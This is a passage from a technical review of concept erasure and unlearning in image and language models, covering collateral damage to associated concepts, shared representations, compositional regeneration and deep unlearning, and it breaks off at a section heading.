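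SAEParate also needs more preparation. Training the autoencoder for pairs used labels for objects and styles and took about 69 hours on one high-end processor. Each of the 50 target pairs also needed its own number of features and strength of suppression. After that, erasing a pair adds about 2% to image generation time, and the provider can switch the erasure off. It isn't clear how well this would work for a theme such as underage drinking, which has no fixed list of labelled pairs.

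### Concepts lost by association

Erasing something can also damage concepts outside the target that often appear with it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, call these CARE concepts and propose a score for them. They erased single concepts, not combinations, and chose one harmless CARE concept for each: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh, and "freshwater" for the tench, a fish.

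The CARE score uses prompts that name only the companion, such as "a calm depiction of stars". For each image, CLIP compares the companion's name with 80 names of everyday objects. The score is the share of images for which the companion comes first:

| | Person | Stars | Freshwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
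| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO are designed to erase a concept in a way that withstands attempts to recover it. After STEREO erased nudity from a model, the model rarely produced a recognisable portrait when asked for an ordinary portrait of a person.

The CARE score detects damage to the network, since deleting the overlap with the target can't explain this loss. As with the earlier prompt "a cat", that overlap is small on a prompt that names only stars, so deleting it would leave nearly all the stars.

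Kim, Lee and colleagues designed ReCARE to avoid this damage. It builds a list of companions automatically by generating 500 images of the target, finding the words that CLIP most often matches to them, and discarding those that are too close to the target or unrelated to it. A loss then penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the remaining 40 to 70 words.

The word used to protect a concept can affect how well the concept survives. In a preliminary experiment on STEREO, Kim, Lee and colleagues protected people during training by using either "person" or "figure" as the word to preserve. When they then gave the model the prompt "A person", a detector found a person in 64% of images if the preserved word was "person" and 92% if it was "figure". This suggests that naming a part once may not protect it reliably, and that the synonyms in CoGFD's graph may be useful for the parts as well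 as the combinations.

The CARE score is the closest of these measures to a margin, because it counts how often a concept appears. It correlated well with human counts (0.905), but its level depends heavily on the detector. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, the unedited model's score for "person" dropped from 0.97 to 0.47. They say the ranking of methods stayed consistent, but AdvUnlearn has the highest SigLIP score in their table, 0.80, even though they describe it as the weakest in the text. The 0.80 may be a misprint for 0.08, but even with that correction, the rank correlation between the CLIP and SigLIP scores is only about 0.66.

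Testing only one companion concept per erased target is also not enough. MACE, another erasure method, scored 0.95 for "person" after erasing nudity but 0.05 for "stars" after erasing Van Gogh. A developer who erased cat sketches should test cats, sketches, and things that tend to appear with them, such as yarn, whiskers and pencils.

### From accuracy scores to margins

The UnlearnCanvas results contain enough information for a rough estimate of the margins. Suppose a service receives one request for each of the benchmark's 1,000 object-style pairs, and CoGFD erases cats in sketch style. Suppose also that Nie and colleagues' averages apply to all the other pairs, and that when the model draws the wrong object or style, the mistakes are spread evenly over the alternatives:

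| Expected number in 1,000 images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cats on requests for cats | 49.4 | 45.9 |
| Cats on other requests | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All cats | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| Sketches on requests for sketches | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| Sketches on other requests | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All sketches | 20.0 | 18.0 |

The margin for cats falls by only about 3%, partly because the edited model's errors offset each other. It draws fewer cats when people ask for them and more when people ask for something else, so the margin alone understates the edit's effect.

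In this example, sketches become about 10% rarer. More than half of the drop on sketch requests comes from requests for sketches of other things, which a perfect edit would have left unchanged. The remainder comes from the one erased request.

These estimates depend on how the mistakes are distributed. If none of the wrongly drawn objects were cats, the number of cats would fall by 7% instead of 3%. Nie and colleagues' classifiers assigned a label to every image, so a table of requested labels against assigned ones would show the actual distribution.

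Every prompt in this test also names both an object and a style, so the results don't cover prompts such as "an animal in any style", where the frequency of cats and sketches depends on the model. Nie and colleagues also generated images for ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The Fréchet inception distance between the edited and original models' images was 1.56, compared with 2.74 for UCE and 2.98 for ESD. This suggests that the edit changed the output as a whole relatively little, but measuring the margins for that mix of prompts would have required running both detectors on the same images.

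Measuring frequencies would still miss attributes that end up on the wrong object, like the blue dog described earlier. Dai and colleagues report how often, after a single object is erased, its attribute appears on an object that should stay. The unedited model scored 35% on this measure. Six methods that change the model's weights scored between 52% and 61%, and one that edits only the encoded prompt scored 82%. Dai and colleagues' own method, which also leaves the weights alone but is designed to keep each attribute attached to its noun, scored 38%. Nobody has reported the same measure for CoGFD, TRuST or SAEParate, whose edits could separate a cat from a sketch style and attach the style to whatever else is in the picture.

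## How shared representations spread the damage

Emptying one cell of the table must change other cells or the margins. The edited image models lost more than this arithmetic requires, and shared weights are a likely cause. An edit to cat sketches spreads to other cats and other sketches to a degree that depends on how the network represents the combination. A single linear layer is enough to show why.

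### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W. The keys and values in a cross-attention layer come from layers of this kind. Let a be the input for "cat" and b the input for "sketch", and suppose that the input for "cat sketch" is simply their sum. An edit that adds a matrix E to W changes the output for x by Ex. Leaving cats and sketches alone requires Ea = 0 and Eb = 0, and therefore

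E(a + b) = Ea + Eb = 0

The output for cat sketches can't change either, however many weights the layer has.

Many layers also add a constant vector, called a bias, to every output. An engineer who also edits the bias can change the output for a + b by some vector d without changing the outputs for a and b. But the output for an input of zero, which stands here for images with neither concept, then changes by −d.

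A selective edit becomes possible if the combined input has a component of its own. Let the input for "cat sketch" be a + b + r, where r is at right angles to both a and b. The edit can now act on r alone, and the smallest matrix that changes the output for cat sketches by d is

E = d rᵀ / |r|²

The edit's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is |d| / |r|. If r is ten times shorter, the edit has to be ten times larger for the same d.

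A large edit also affects other inputs. Take an unrelated input u of length 1, such as the one for "tractor", and let c be its overlap with the direction of r (the dot product of u and r/|r|). The output for u changes by (c / |r|) d. If |r| = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the output for "tractor" shifts by half the change intended for cat sketches. If |r| were 1, it would shift by only 5% of that change.

An engineer who knows about u can also require Eu = 0. For a single input unrelated to cats and sketches, this constraint makes the edit only about 0.1% larger. But if the edit must still change the output for cat sketches, a layer with 1,000 input dimensions can keep its output fixed for at most 999 linearly independent inputs, and a deployed model receives far more prompts than that.

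Small overlaps like 0.05 are probably common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how networks represent features as directions in activation space. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called *superposition*.

### How a nonlinear unit can separate a combination

Networks are more than linear layers, and the units between those layers can produce a component like r. A common one is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative numbers into zero. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, write the logical AND of two signals as

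ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ is 1 when the image contains a cat and x₂ is 1 when it is a sketch. The unit outputs 1 for cat sketches and 0 for everything else, so an engineer can change its outgoing weights without affecting images that have only one of the concepts. Without the bias of −1, the unit would also respond to either concept alone. In a small network that Adler and colleagues trained on a formula made of ANDs, the first-layer biases averaged −0.61.

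The separation is exact only when the signals are 0 or 1. An image with a cat signal of 2 and no sketch signal also makes the unit output 1, so the edit would affect that image too.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that linear classifiers may be able to read each of two features from a layer but not their AND, even if the two features' classifiers use perpendicular directions.

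A linear classifier can detect cat sketches in a layer that has no separate component for them. When r is zero and the inputs are 0, a, b and a + b, the classifier can pick out cat sketches perfectly by adding the two signals and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. The linear edit cannot do the same because it has no threshold. A more informative test is to train a linear classifier for "exactly one of the two concepts". When r is zero, no threshold on a weighted sum can separate those inputs from the other two, so if the classifier succeeds, the layer has an extra component.

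### Whether trained models do this

In language models, the effects of individual features mostly add up, with small interactions on top. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active sparse-autoencoder features in one layer for each prompt and removed random subsets of them. They recorded how this changed a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right form of a verb. They then tried to predict the result with one effect per feature, or with an extra term for each pair. The term for a pair is an average of

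behaviour with both − behaviour with the first only − behaviour with the second only + behaviour with neither

which is the alternating sum from the log-linear expansion, with behaviour in place of log-probability.

When Ma and colleagues added up single effects, some variation remained unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though usually not much. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was about 2%, compared with 12% when they described the same activations along randomly rotated axes. Including the effects of pairs improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 settings they tested, raising the average correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

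Some interaction is expected in any nonlinear network, so its size matters more than its presence. If cat and sketch features in an image model behave similarly, r is likely to be short and a selective edit large. But additivity was much worse when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer a model on exam questions, where pairs raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

Some combinations do get a direction of their own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Starbucks" in *PolySAE*. An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of features, so without a separate feature for Starbucks, it can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions a star and coffee. PolySAE adds terms for the products of two or three features, and each product has its own direction. On four language models, it rebuilt activations about as accurately as ordinary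 autoencoders, and classifiers trained on its features scored about 8% higher on average. Steering a model along the directions for these products also moved its output towards the combined meaning.

The strength of these interactions had almost no correlation with how often the features occurred together (0.06), compared with 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary autoencoder. A combination may therefore be common in the training data without having its own direction. Whether the combination means something that its parts don't seems to matter more. Starbucks has a meaning of its own, but a sketch of a cat is just a sketch and a cat, which suggests that cat sketches would be harder to edit selectively. "Kids drinking wine" may fall somewhere in between, because it also requires the children to be drinking the wine.

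Associations between words can also sit in different layers from other knowledge about them. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Andoria. After training on text that stated the facts directly, the models gave the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is", but were just as likely to give it after "is not", because they had learned which words go together. Zhang and colleagues then reset the fine-tuned layers to their earlier values a few at a time, and found these word associations mainly in the middle layers. Facts that the models had learned from indirect descriptions, and could reason with, were in the lowest third of the layers.

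This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove an association and keep the rest. But the models had learned these facts in a brief fine-tuning run, and associations from pretraining may be spread more widely.

### Subtracting the trace of a combination

One editing method makes the problem of shared directions easy to calculate. Neuroscientists use the word *engram* for the physical trace of a memory, and Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, define a counterpart for the weights of a network. For each concept i, they run examples through the network, collect the inputs x to a layer, and add up the matrices xxᵀ to get Σᵢ. The engram of concept i in that layer is

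Wᵢ = W Σᵢ (Σ₁ + … + Σₙ)⁻¹

with a pseudoinverse if the sum has no inverse. To remove any set of concepts, one subtracts their engrams from W, multiplied by a chosen strength α. There is no further training. Where several concepts use the same direction, the formula divides it among them according to how much each one's inputs vary along it.

Suppose we apply this to the earlier sample with 200 cat sketches, 800 other cats, 300 other sketches and 8,700 images with neither. Let a and b have length 1 and be at right angles. Let the 8,700 other inputs overlap with the direction of r by 0.05 or −0.05 at random, and with a and b not at all. Subtracting the cat-sketch engram at full strength takes some fraction of the cat-sketch output away from the output for each kind of image:

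| Length of r | Taken from cat sketches | Taken from other cats | Taken from other sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 13% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 12% | 33% |
| 1 | 91% | 2% | 6% |

When r is zero, the changes to other cats and other sketches add up to the change to cat sketches, because the layer is linear. The edit damages other sketches more than other cats, for the same reason that deletion and rescaling do. Giving r a length of 0.1 barely reduces the damage. The 8,700 other inputs together vary about 11 times as much along r as the 200 cat sketches do, so the formula gives them most of the weight in that direction.

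Kwon and colleagues tested their method on whole classes and whole subjects, where more directions belong only to the target. With Llama-3.2-1B and a set of fictitious authors, it left less verbatim memorisation than any of the eight iterative methods they compared it with (0.028, against 0.095 for the next best). It did worse on a measure of privacy, scoring 0.65 against 0.95 for the best method. The iterative methods needed about 30 times as much computation.

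They also added and subtracted the traces for glasses and goatees in a model that reconstructs faces. Subtracting both is meant to remove glasses and goatees from every face. Removing only the faces that have both would require a trace for the pair, which brings back the problem in the table.

### Erasing an AND from a network that people can read

In very small networks, researchers can see directly what an edit does to a conjunction. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on formulas made of several clauses. Each clause is an AND of a few yes-or-no variables, and the network should output yes if at least one clause is true. Some neurons in the trained networks detect one or more clauses. Others suppress false positives from variables that are true when no clause is.

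Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to copy the old one without showing it examples of the clause. The researchers tuned each method so that the network recognised no examples of the target clause and as many examples of the other clauses as possible.

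They then trained the edited networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) on the other clauses only. They counted the erased clause as recovered if the network recognised 80% of its examples again:

| Method | Change in the clause's weights | Runs in which the clause came back | Median epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 46% | 37 |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 83% | 14 |
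| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0% | – |

Gradient ascent and task vectors made the network stop recognising the clause but barely changed the weights that encode it. The change is measured as a cosine distance, which is 0 if the weights keep their old direction and 1 if they are at right angles to it.

The clauses in this table had no variables in common, so shared variables can't explain why training on one clause would restore another, but the clauses do share neurons. Kodama and colleagues measured the direction the weights moved during recovery from task-vector erasure, and between 96% and 100% of the movement was along the line of the original edit. For a clause with four variables, a random weight change would average about 42% along that line. They conclude that training on the remaining clauses restores the features those clauses share with the erased one.

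A nonlinear network can therefore lose one conjunction and keep others, but the easiest way to do this may be a small adjustment that later training undoes. These networks output only whether some clause is true, so the experiment can't show whether they retain the individual parts of the erased clause.

### A lower bound on the damage

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some damage is unavoidable in image models. They represent each prompt by one vector, the average cross-attention output at a chosen layer and denoising step. The *region* of a concept, such as horses, contains the vectors of all prompts whose image shows a horse, along with everything within a distance ρ of them. Three quantities then enter the theorem:

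- κ, the *entanglement coefficient*, is the fraction of the target region's volume that the regions of other concepts also cover.
- ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the edit.
- γ limits how far the edit moves the vectors of other prompts on average, with equal weight for every concept except the target.

The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L comes from the first of these assumptions:

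- *Smoothness:* the probability that an image shows the target changes by at most L times the distance between two vectors. This applies to two prompts in one model and to one prompt before and after the edit.
- *Minimum movement:* a successful edit moves every vector in the target region by at least some positive amount.
- *Mass follows volume:* at least a fraction κ of the prompts for other concepts have vectors in the overlap.

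The assumption about mass and volume appears only in the full proof, in an appendix.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. After the edit, it produces one with probability at most ε, so that probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε. By smoothness, the prompt's vector has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Wang and colleagues argue that this minimum applies throughout the widened region because the movement varies continuously. At least a fraction κ of the other prompts lie in the overlap and move at least that far, so the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

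Overlap by volume doesn't imply average damage over prompts, though. κ is the fraction of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts, while γ is an average over prompts for everything else. Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.89 for "dog", based on five neighbours among the 64 other concepts in their vocabulary, and report negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt for those five lay in the overlap, that would be only 5/64 of the prompts, or about 8%. The guaranteed average movement would then be less than a tenth of what the theorem states. Replacing κ with the fraction of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap would repair this step.

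The extension to the widened region is a more serious problem. By the smoothness assumption, a prompt within ρ of one that always produces a horse must produce a horse with probability at least 1 − Lρ. A donkey prompt that never produces horses therefore can't be within ρ of a prompt that always does unless ρ is at least 1/L. If g is the probability that a prompt originally produced the target, smoothness requires the edit to move the prompt's vector by only (g − ε)/L. For the prompt "a cat", which has a 2% chance of producing a cat sketch, this distance is close to zero. This agrees with the arithmetic for individual prompts, where an edit could leave "a cat" almost unchanged.

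So the smoothness assumption by itself doesn't imply damage on prompts that never produced the target. That would also require assuming that an edit can't treat nearby vectors very differently. In a linear layer it can, but changing the output for one input by d while leaving the output for another input at distance s unchanged requires an edit of size at least |d|/s. The closer the two inputs are, the larger this minimum becomes. A large edit is likely to disturb other outputs too, but only experiments can show how much.

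### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues used 13 methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They tested each edited model with prompts that named the target, prompts that only hinted at it (such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse), prompts for similar concepts and prompts for unrelated ones. CLIP then chose the best of 65 labels for each image. The scores for neighbours and unrelated concepts are percentages of the unedited model's accuracy:

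| Method | Target erased | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRuST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron (without castles) | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
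| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method both erased more than 90% of the target and kept more than 80% of its neighbours. STEREO erased 99.8% of the target but kept only 18.0% of its neighbours. SEOT, which adjusts the encoded prompt without changing the weights, kept 85.1% of the neighbours but still generated the target on 24.5% of the prompts that hinted at it, compared with 58.7% for the unedited model.

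Every method damaged similar concepts more than unrelated ones, which is good evidence that damage spreads through similarity. Measurements inside the network support this. When TRuST erased horses, it moved the vectors for horse prompts by an average of 15.8, those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1. ESD also damaged similar concepts selectively in FLUX, a newer image model with a different architecture.

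The comparison is weaker evidence for an unavoidable limit. SLD generated the target on 0.5% of the hinting prompts, compared with 3.5% for STEREO, and preserved more than three times as much of the neighbouring concepts. Since SLD erased the target about as thoroughly with much less damage, most of STEREO's damage must come from its particular method.

The choice of neighbours also complicates the results. Wang and colleagues found that STEREO kept less as κ̂, their estimate of κ, increased. But some of the neighbours are examples of the target. All five for "dog" are dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that has completely lost dogs shouldn't be able to draw a labrador. Counting such cases gives the same ranking as κ̂:

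| Target | κ̂ | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | Neighbours kept by STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |

A few of these classifications are debatable, and with only five targets the experiment can't separate the effect of overlapping representations from that of overlapping definitions. When Wang and colleagues added five more targets, with κ̂ from 0.37 to 0.83, the average kept by four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The estimate κ̂ also depends on the step at which it is measured. For castles it is 0.27 at step 25 of 50 but 0.77 at step 10, about the same as for cats and horses. This matters for combinations because CoGFD made its edit at the early steps.

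A test on a combination such as cat sketches would avoid the problem with definitions, because cat photographs and sketches of houses are not cat sketches. Wang and colleagues tested only whole objects and list artistic styles among the things they left out. An evaluator could estimate how many prompts for cats, and how many for other sketches, have vectors close to those of cat sketches. This would give a rough warning of whether cats or sketches are more at risk.

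### Separating knowledge before an edit

Comparing targets can't prove that shared representations cause the damage, since dogs and castles differ in many ways. A better experiment keeps the target, the data and the unlearning method the same and changes only the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, then tried to make them forget biology, which makes up about 3.7% of the text.

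To vary how much biology shared with everything else, they used *selective gradient masking*. In each of the network's 16 blocks, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. While masking is on, training treats three groups of text differently:

- Biology articles update only the reserved weights.
- A random 10% of other articles pass through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest has to work without it.
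- The remaining articles update all the weights as usual.

The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. By three measures of distance between internal representations, biology became more separate from other subjects as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without telling the methods which weights were reserved. They compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the prediction loss on biology text. The damage is the rise in loss on the text to keep:

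| Method | How it forgets | Damage in the most separated models, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) | Raises the loss on biology, mostly on words the model predicts confidently | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization (WDR) | Moves the weights away from their old values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes activations for biology towards random directions | About 4 times lower |

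The result is clearest for WGA, where the models with at least 60% masking did much better than the others. For WDR, the error bars overlap. RMU did little damage to any model, so a fourfold reduction matters less in practice, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

The unlearning methods never trained on medicine, chemistry or earth science, which are close to biology and so more exposed to damage. On those subjects, the damage from WGA was again about four times lower in the separated models. The results for WDR suggested the same pattern, and those for RMU were unclear.

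This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. It isn't conclusive, because masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, which might make forgetting easier even if the representations overlapped as much as before. Wybitul and colleagues accept that masking may have changed other properties of the models.

A developer who expects to edit a model later should separate the likely targets during training. For cat sketches, this would mean reserving some weights for them and training the rest on cat photographs and on sketches of other things. The developer has to guess which combinations will matter, when even ten concepts form 45 pairs, and needs labels for those combinations before training starts.

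Separation may also be possible after training. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a loss that pulls the representation of each text to forget towards that of its paraphrase and pushes it away from the representations of texts to keep. Adding this loss to five unlearning methods improved their overall scores in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark, and cut a measure of entanglement by up to 88%. Separating the representations first, without trying to forget anything, also made an unmodified unlearning method work better afterwards.

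To prepare for removing cat sketches, one would push their prompts away from prompts for cats and for other sketches. In the linear layer, this amounts to making r longer. Increasing |r| from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the shift in the tractor example from half the intended change to a tenth. SAEParate's contrastive loss does something similar for object-style pairs.

Tang and Khanna worked with subjects such as fictitious authors and news articles, whose content is hard to infer from what remains. Cat sketches are easier to infer because, however well a developer separates them, the rest of the network must still represent what cats look like and how to draw a sketch.

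## When a model can rebuild the combination from its parts

*Compositional generalisation* is a model's ability to combine concepts that appeared only separately in its training data. An edited model could use this ability to rebuild a combination from the parts that the developer protected.

### Multiplying separate influences

Write p(x) for the probability of image x when there is no prompt. If one can tell from the image alone whether it contains a cat and whether it is a sketch, Bayes' rule gives

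p(x | cat and sketch) ∝ p(x) × [p(x | cat) / p(x)] × [p(x | sketch) / p(x)]

Each bracket is the influence of one concept, and there is no bracket for the pair. A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates the slope of the log-probability, up to a scaling factor, so the product turns into a sum:

ε(x_t, cat) + ε(x_t, sketch) − ε(x_t)

where the last term is the prediction without a prompt. The sum is only an approximation at the noisier steps, because heavy noise hides both concepts and they may then depend on each other.

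A model can produce cat sketches on request without a learned link between cats and sketches. Suppose an edited model meets the independence target, with cats in 10% of images and sketches in 5%. If the word "cat" in a prompt multiplies the odds of a cat by 171 and "sketch" multiplies the odds of a sketch by 361, each concept reaches a probability of 0.95. The odds ratio stays at 1, so about 90% of the images are cat sketches, as in the earlier example of a combined prompt.

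A zero target is harder to undo this way. If cat sketches have a probability of exactly zero without a prompt, the formula for them becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The network's output then depends on how it extrapolates, which only experiments can determine.

### Combinations absent from training

Deleting every cat sketch from a captioned dataset also deletes the captions that describe one, so none of the remaining examples train the network to answer "a sketch of a cat" with something else. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) says that a model that fits the true distribution of images for the sets of concepts in its training data generalises compositionally if it also fits the true distribution for a strictly larger collection of sets.

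In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on pictures of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. They varied two properties at a time, such as colour and shape, and withheld some combinations, but every colour and every shape still appeared in training. They judged the results with image-processing rules, such as matching a shape against templates.

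On combinations from the training set, accuracy was at least 99%. On withheld combinations, it depended on the properties and on the share of combinations in the training set:

| Pair of properties | Property scored | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
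| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The last pair never improved. Most of those images had touching objects, which the scoring rule merged into one.

With the total number of images fixed, showing the model more combinations of colour and shape raised its accuracy on unseen combinations, while showing it more images of each combination gave no consistent gain. Accuracy on unseen combinations was about 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, 59% to 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

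This suggests that deleting a combination's examples may not remove it. Without its cat sketches, the UnlearnCanvas benchmark would still have cats in 49 other styles and sketches of 19 other objects. If the pattern for coloured shapes holds there, a model retrained on the remaining images would draw cat sketches easily, and a developer would have to delete cats in nearly every style to prevent this. Sethi and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to natural images.

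Their models were much worse at extending a single property beyond its training range. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they drew smaller and larger circles correctly only 52% of the time. For positions well outside the training area, they were correct 30% of the time. Removing a whole part may therefore last longer than removing a pairing, but the developer wanted to keep the parts.

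*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) concludes that plain conditional diffusion models struggle to compose concepts when the combination lies outside the distributions being combined. This is compatible with the finding of Sethi and colleagues because the procedures differ. The 2026 paper's procedure combines predictions only while generating the image, as in the sum above, whereas Sethi and colleagues trained a single network on many other pairs and then gave it the full request. The negative result also covers only "vanilla" models, and the paper suggests that latent diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion, might compose better.

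A better sampling procedure may also help a model produce unseen combinations. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) finds regions of high probability in a trained model, approximates each one with a bell curve, and multiplies the curves to guide generation. Its results suggest that the trained distribution already encodes unseen combinations. So if a model never draws cat sketches from a plain prompt, an evaluator can't conclude that it is unable to draw them.

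An unlearning test could use the design of *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), which withholds whole diagonals from a grid of concept pairs so that each concept still appears in training. Comparing an edited model with one trained on such a grid would show how much of the combination a model can rebuild from the parts alone.

### Facts that follow from other facts

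A language model can rebuild a fact by deducing it. If A and B together imply C, a model that keeps A, B and the ability to infer can recover C. For coherent beliefs, meaning beliefs that obey the laws of probability,

P(C) ≥ P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

The first inequality holds because C is true whenever A and B both are, and the second is the lower Fréchet bound. If A has a probability of 0.98 and B has a probability of 0.97, the probability of C must be at least 0.95. To bring C down to 0.10, a developer would have to lower A and B by a combined total of at least 0.85. As with the prompt that asks for a cat sketch, the developer can choose how to split this reduction but can't avoid it.

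Trained models can violate this bound. The bound assumes that all the numbers come from one distribution over what is true, but a language model is a distribution over text. The probabilities it gives to "yes" after three different questions are conditional on three different prompts, so no law of probability connects them. An edited model can assign a probability of 0.98 to A, 0.97 to B and 0.02 to C.

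That kind of edit is fragile if the model can reason in writing. Suppose it writes down A with probability 0.98, then B with probability 0.97, and then infers C from them with probability 0.9. It will reach C about 86% of the time, even though it almost never gives C as a direct answer.

To prevent this, the developer could make the model forget A or B, but that would remove a fact worth keeping. Weakening the model's ability to infer would do far more damage. The developer could also try to teach the model an exception, so that it reasons normally except about this one pair of facts. This would preserve the most, but it may be hard to teach reliably because networks tend to learn simple rules.

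### Deep unlearning and the minimal set

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the first option into a formal goal. Let K be the facts a model knows and R a set of rules for deducing new ones. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) contains the facts in K and everything that follows from them. Removing a set of facts U achieves *deep unlearning* of a target fact k if

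k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

so the rules can't restore the target from what is left. The set U is *minimal* if no smaller part of it would do. Removing only the target, when other facts still imply it, is *superficial* unlearning.

In their example, the target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and one of the rules makes a husband's child the wife's child too. Suppose we add a fourth fact, that Wyatt's mother is Camila. There are then two minimal sets:

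- the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother and the fact about his father;
- the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother and the fact about Camila's husband.

Either way, the model loses three of the four facts. The developer can choose whether the lost facts include who Wyatt's father is or whom Camila married.

The rule about husbands isn't always true, since Wyatt could be Camila's stepson. Treating the uncertain rule as a third premise changes the lower bound to P(A) + P(B) + P(rule) − 2. If the rule holds in 90% of cases, the bound for the earlier numbers drops from 0.95 to 0.85.

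Wu and colleagues built a benchmark with 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They taught it to four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that a method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

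None of the four methods tested reached 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. Gradient ascent did best, keeping 77% of the other facts in Llama 2 when recall was at least 0.8. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did so with no significant loss. Some targets required removing more than ten other facts as well.

A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. By definition, if even one fact in a minimal set remains, the target can still be deduced from the rules, unless the method happened to remove something else that blocks this.

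### Cutting the supporting paths

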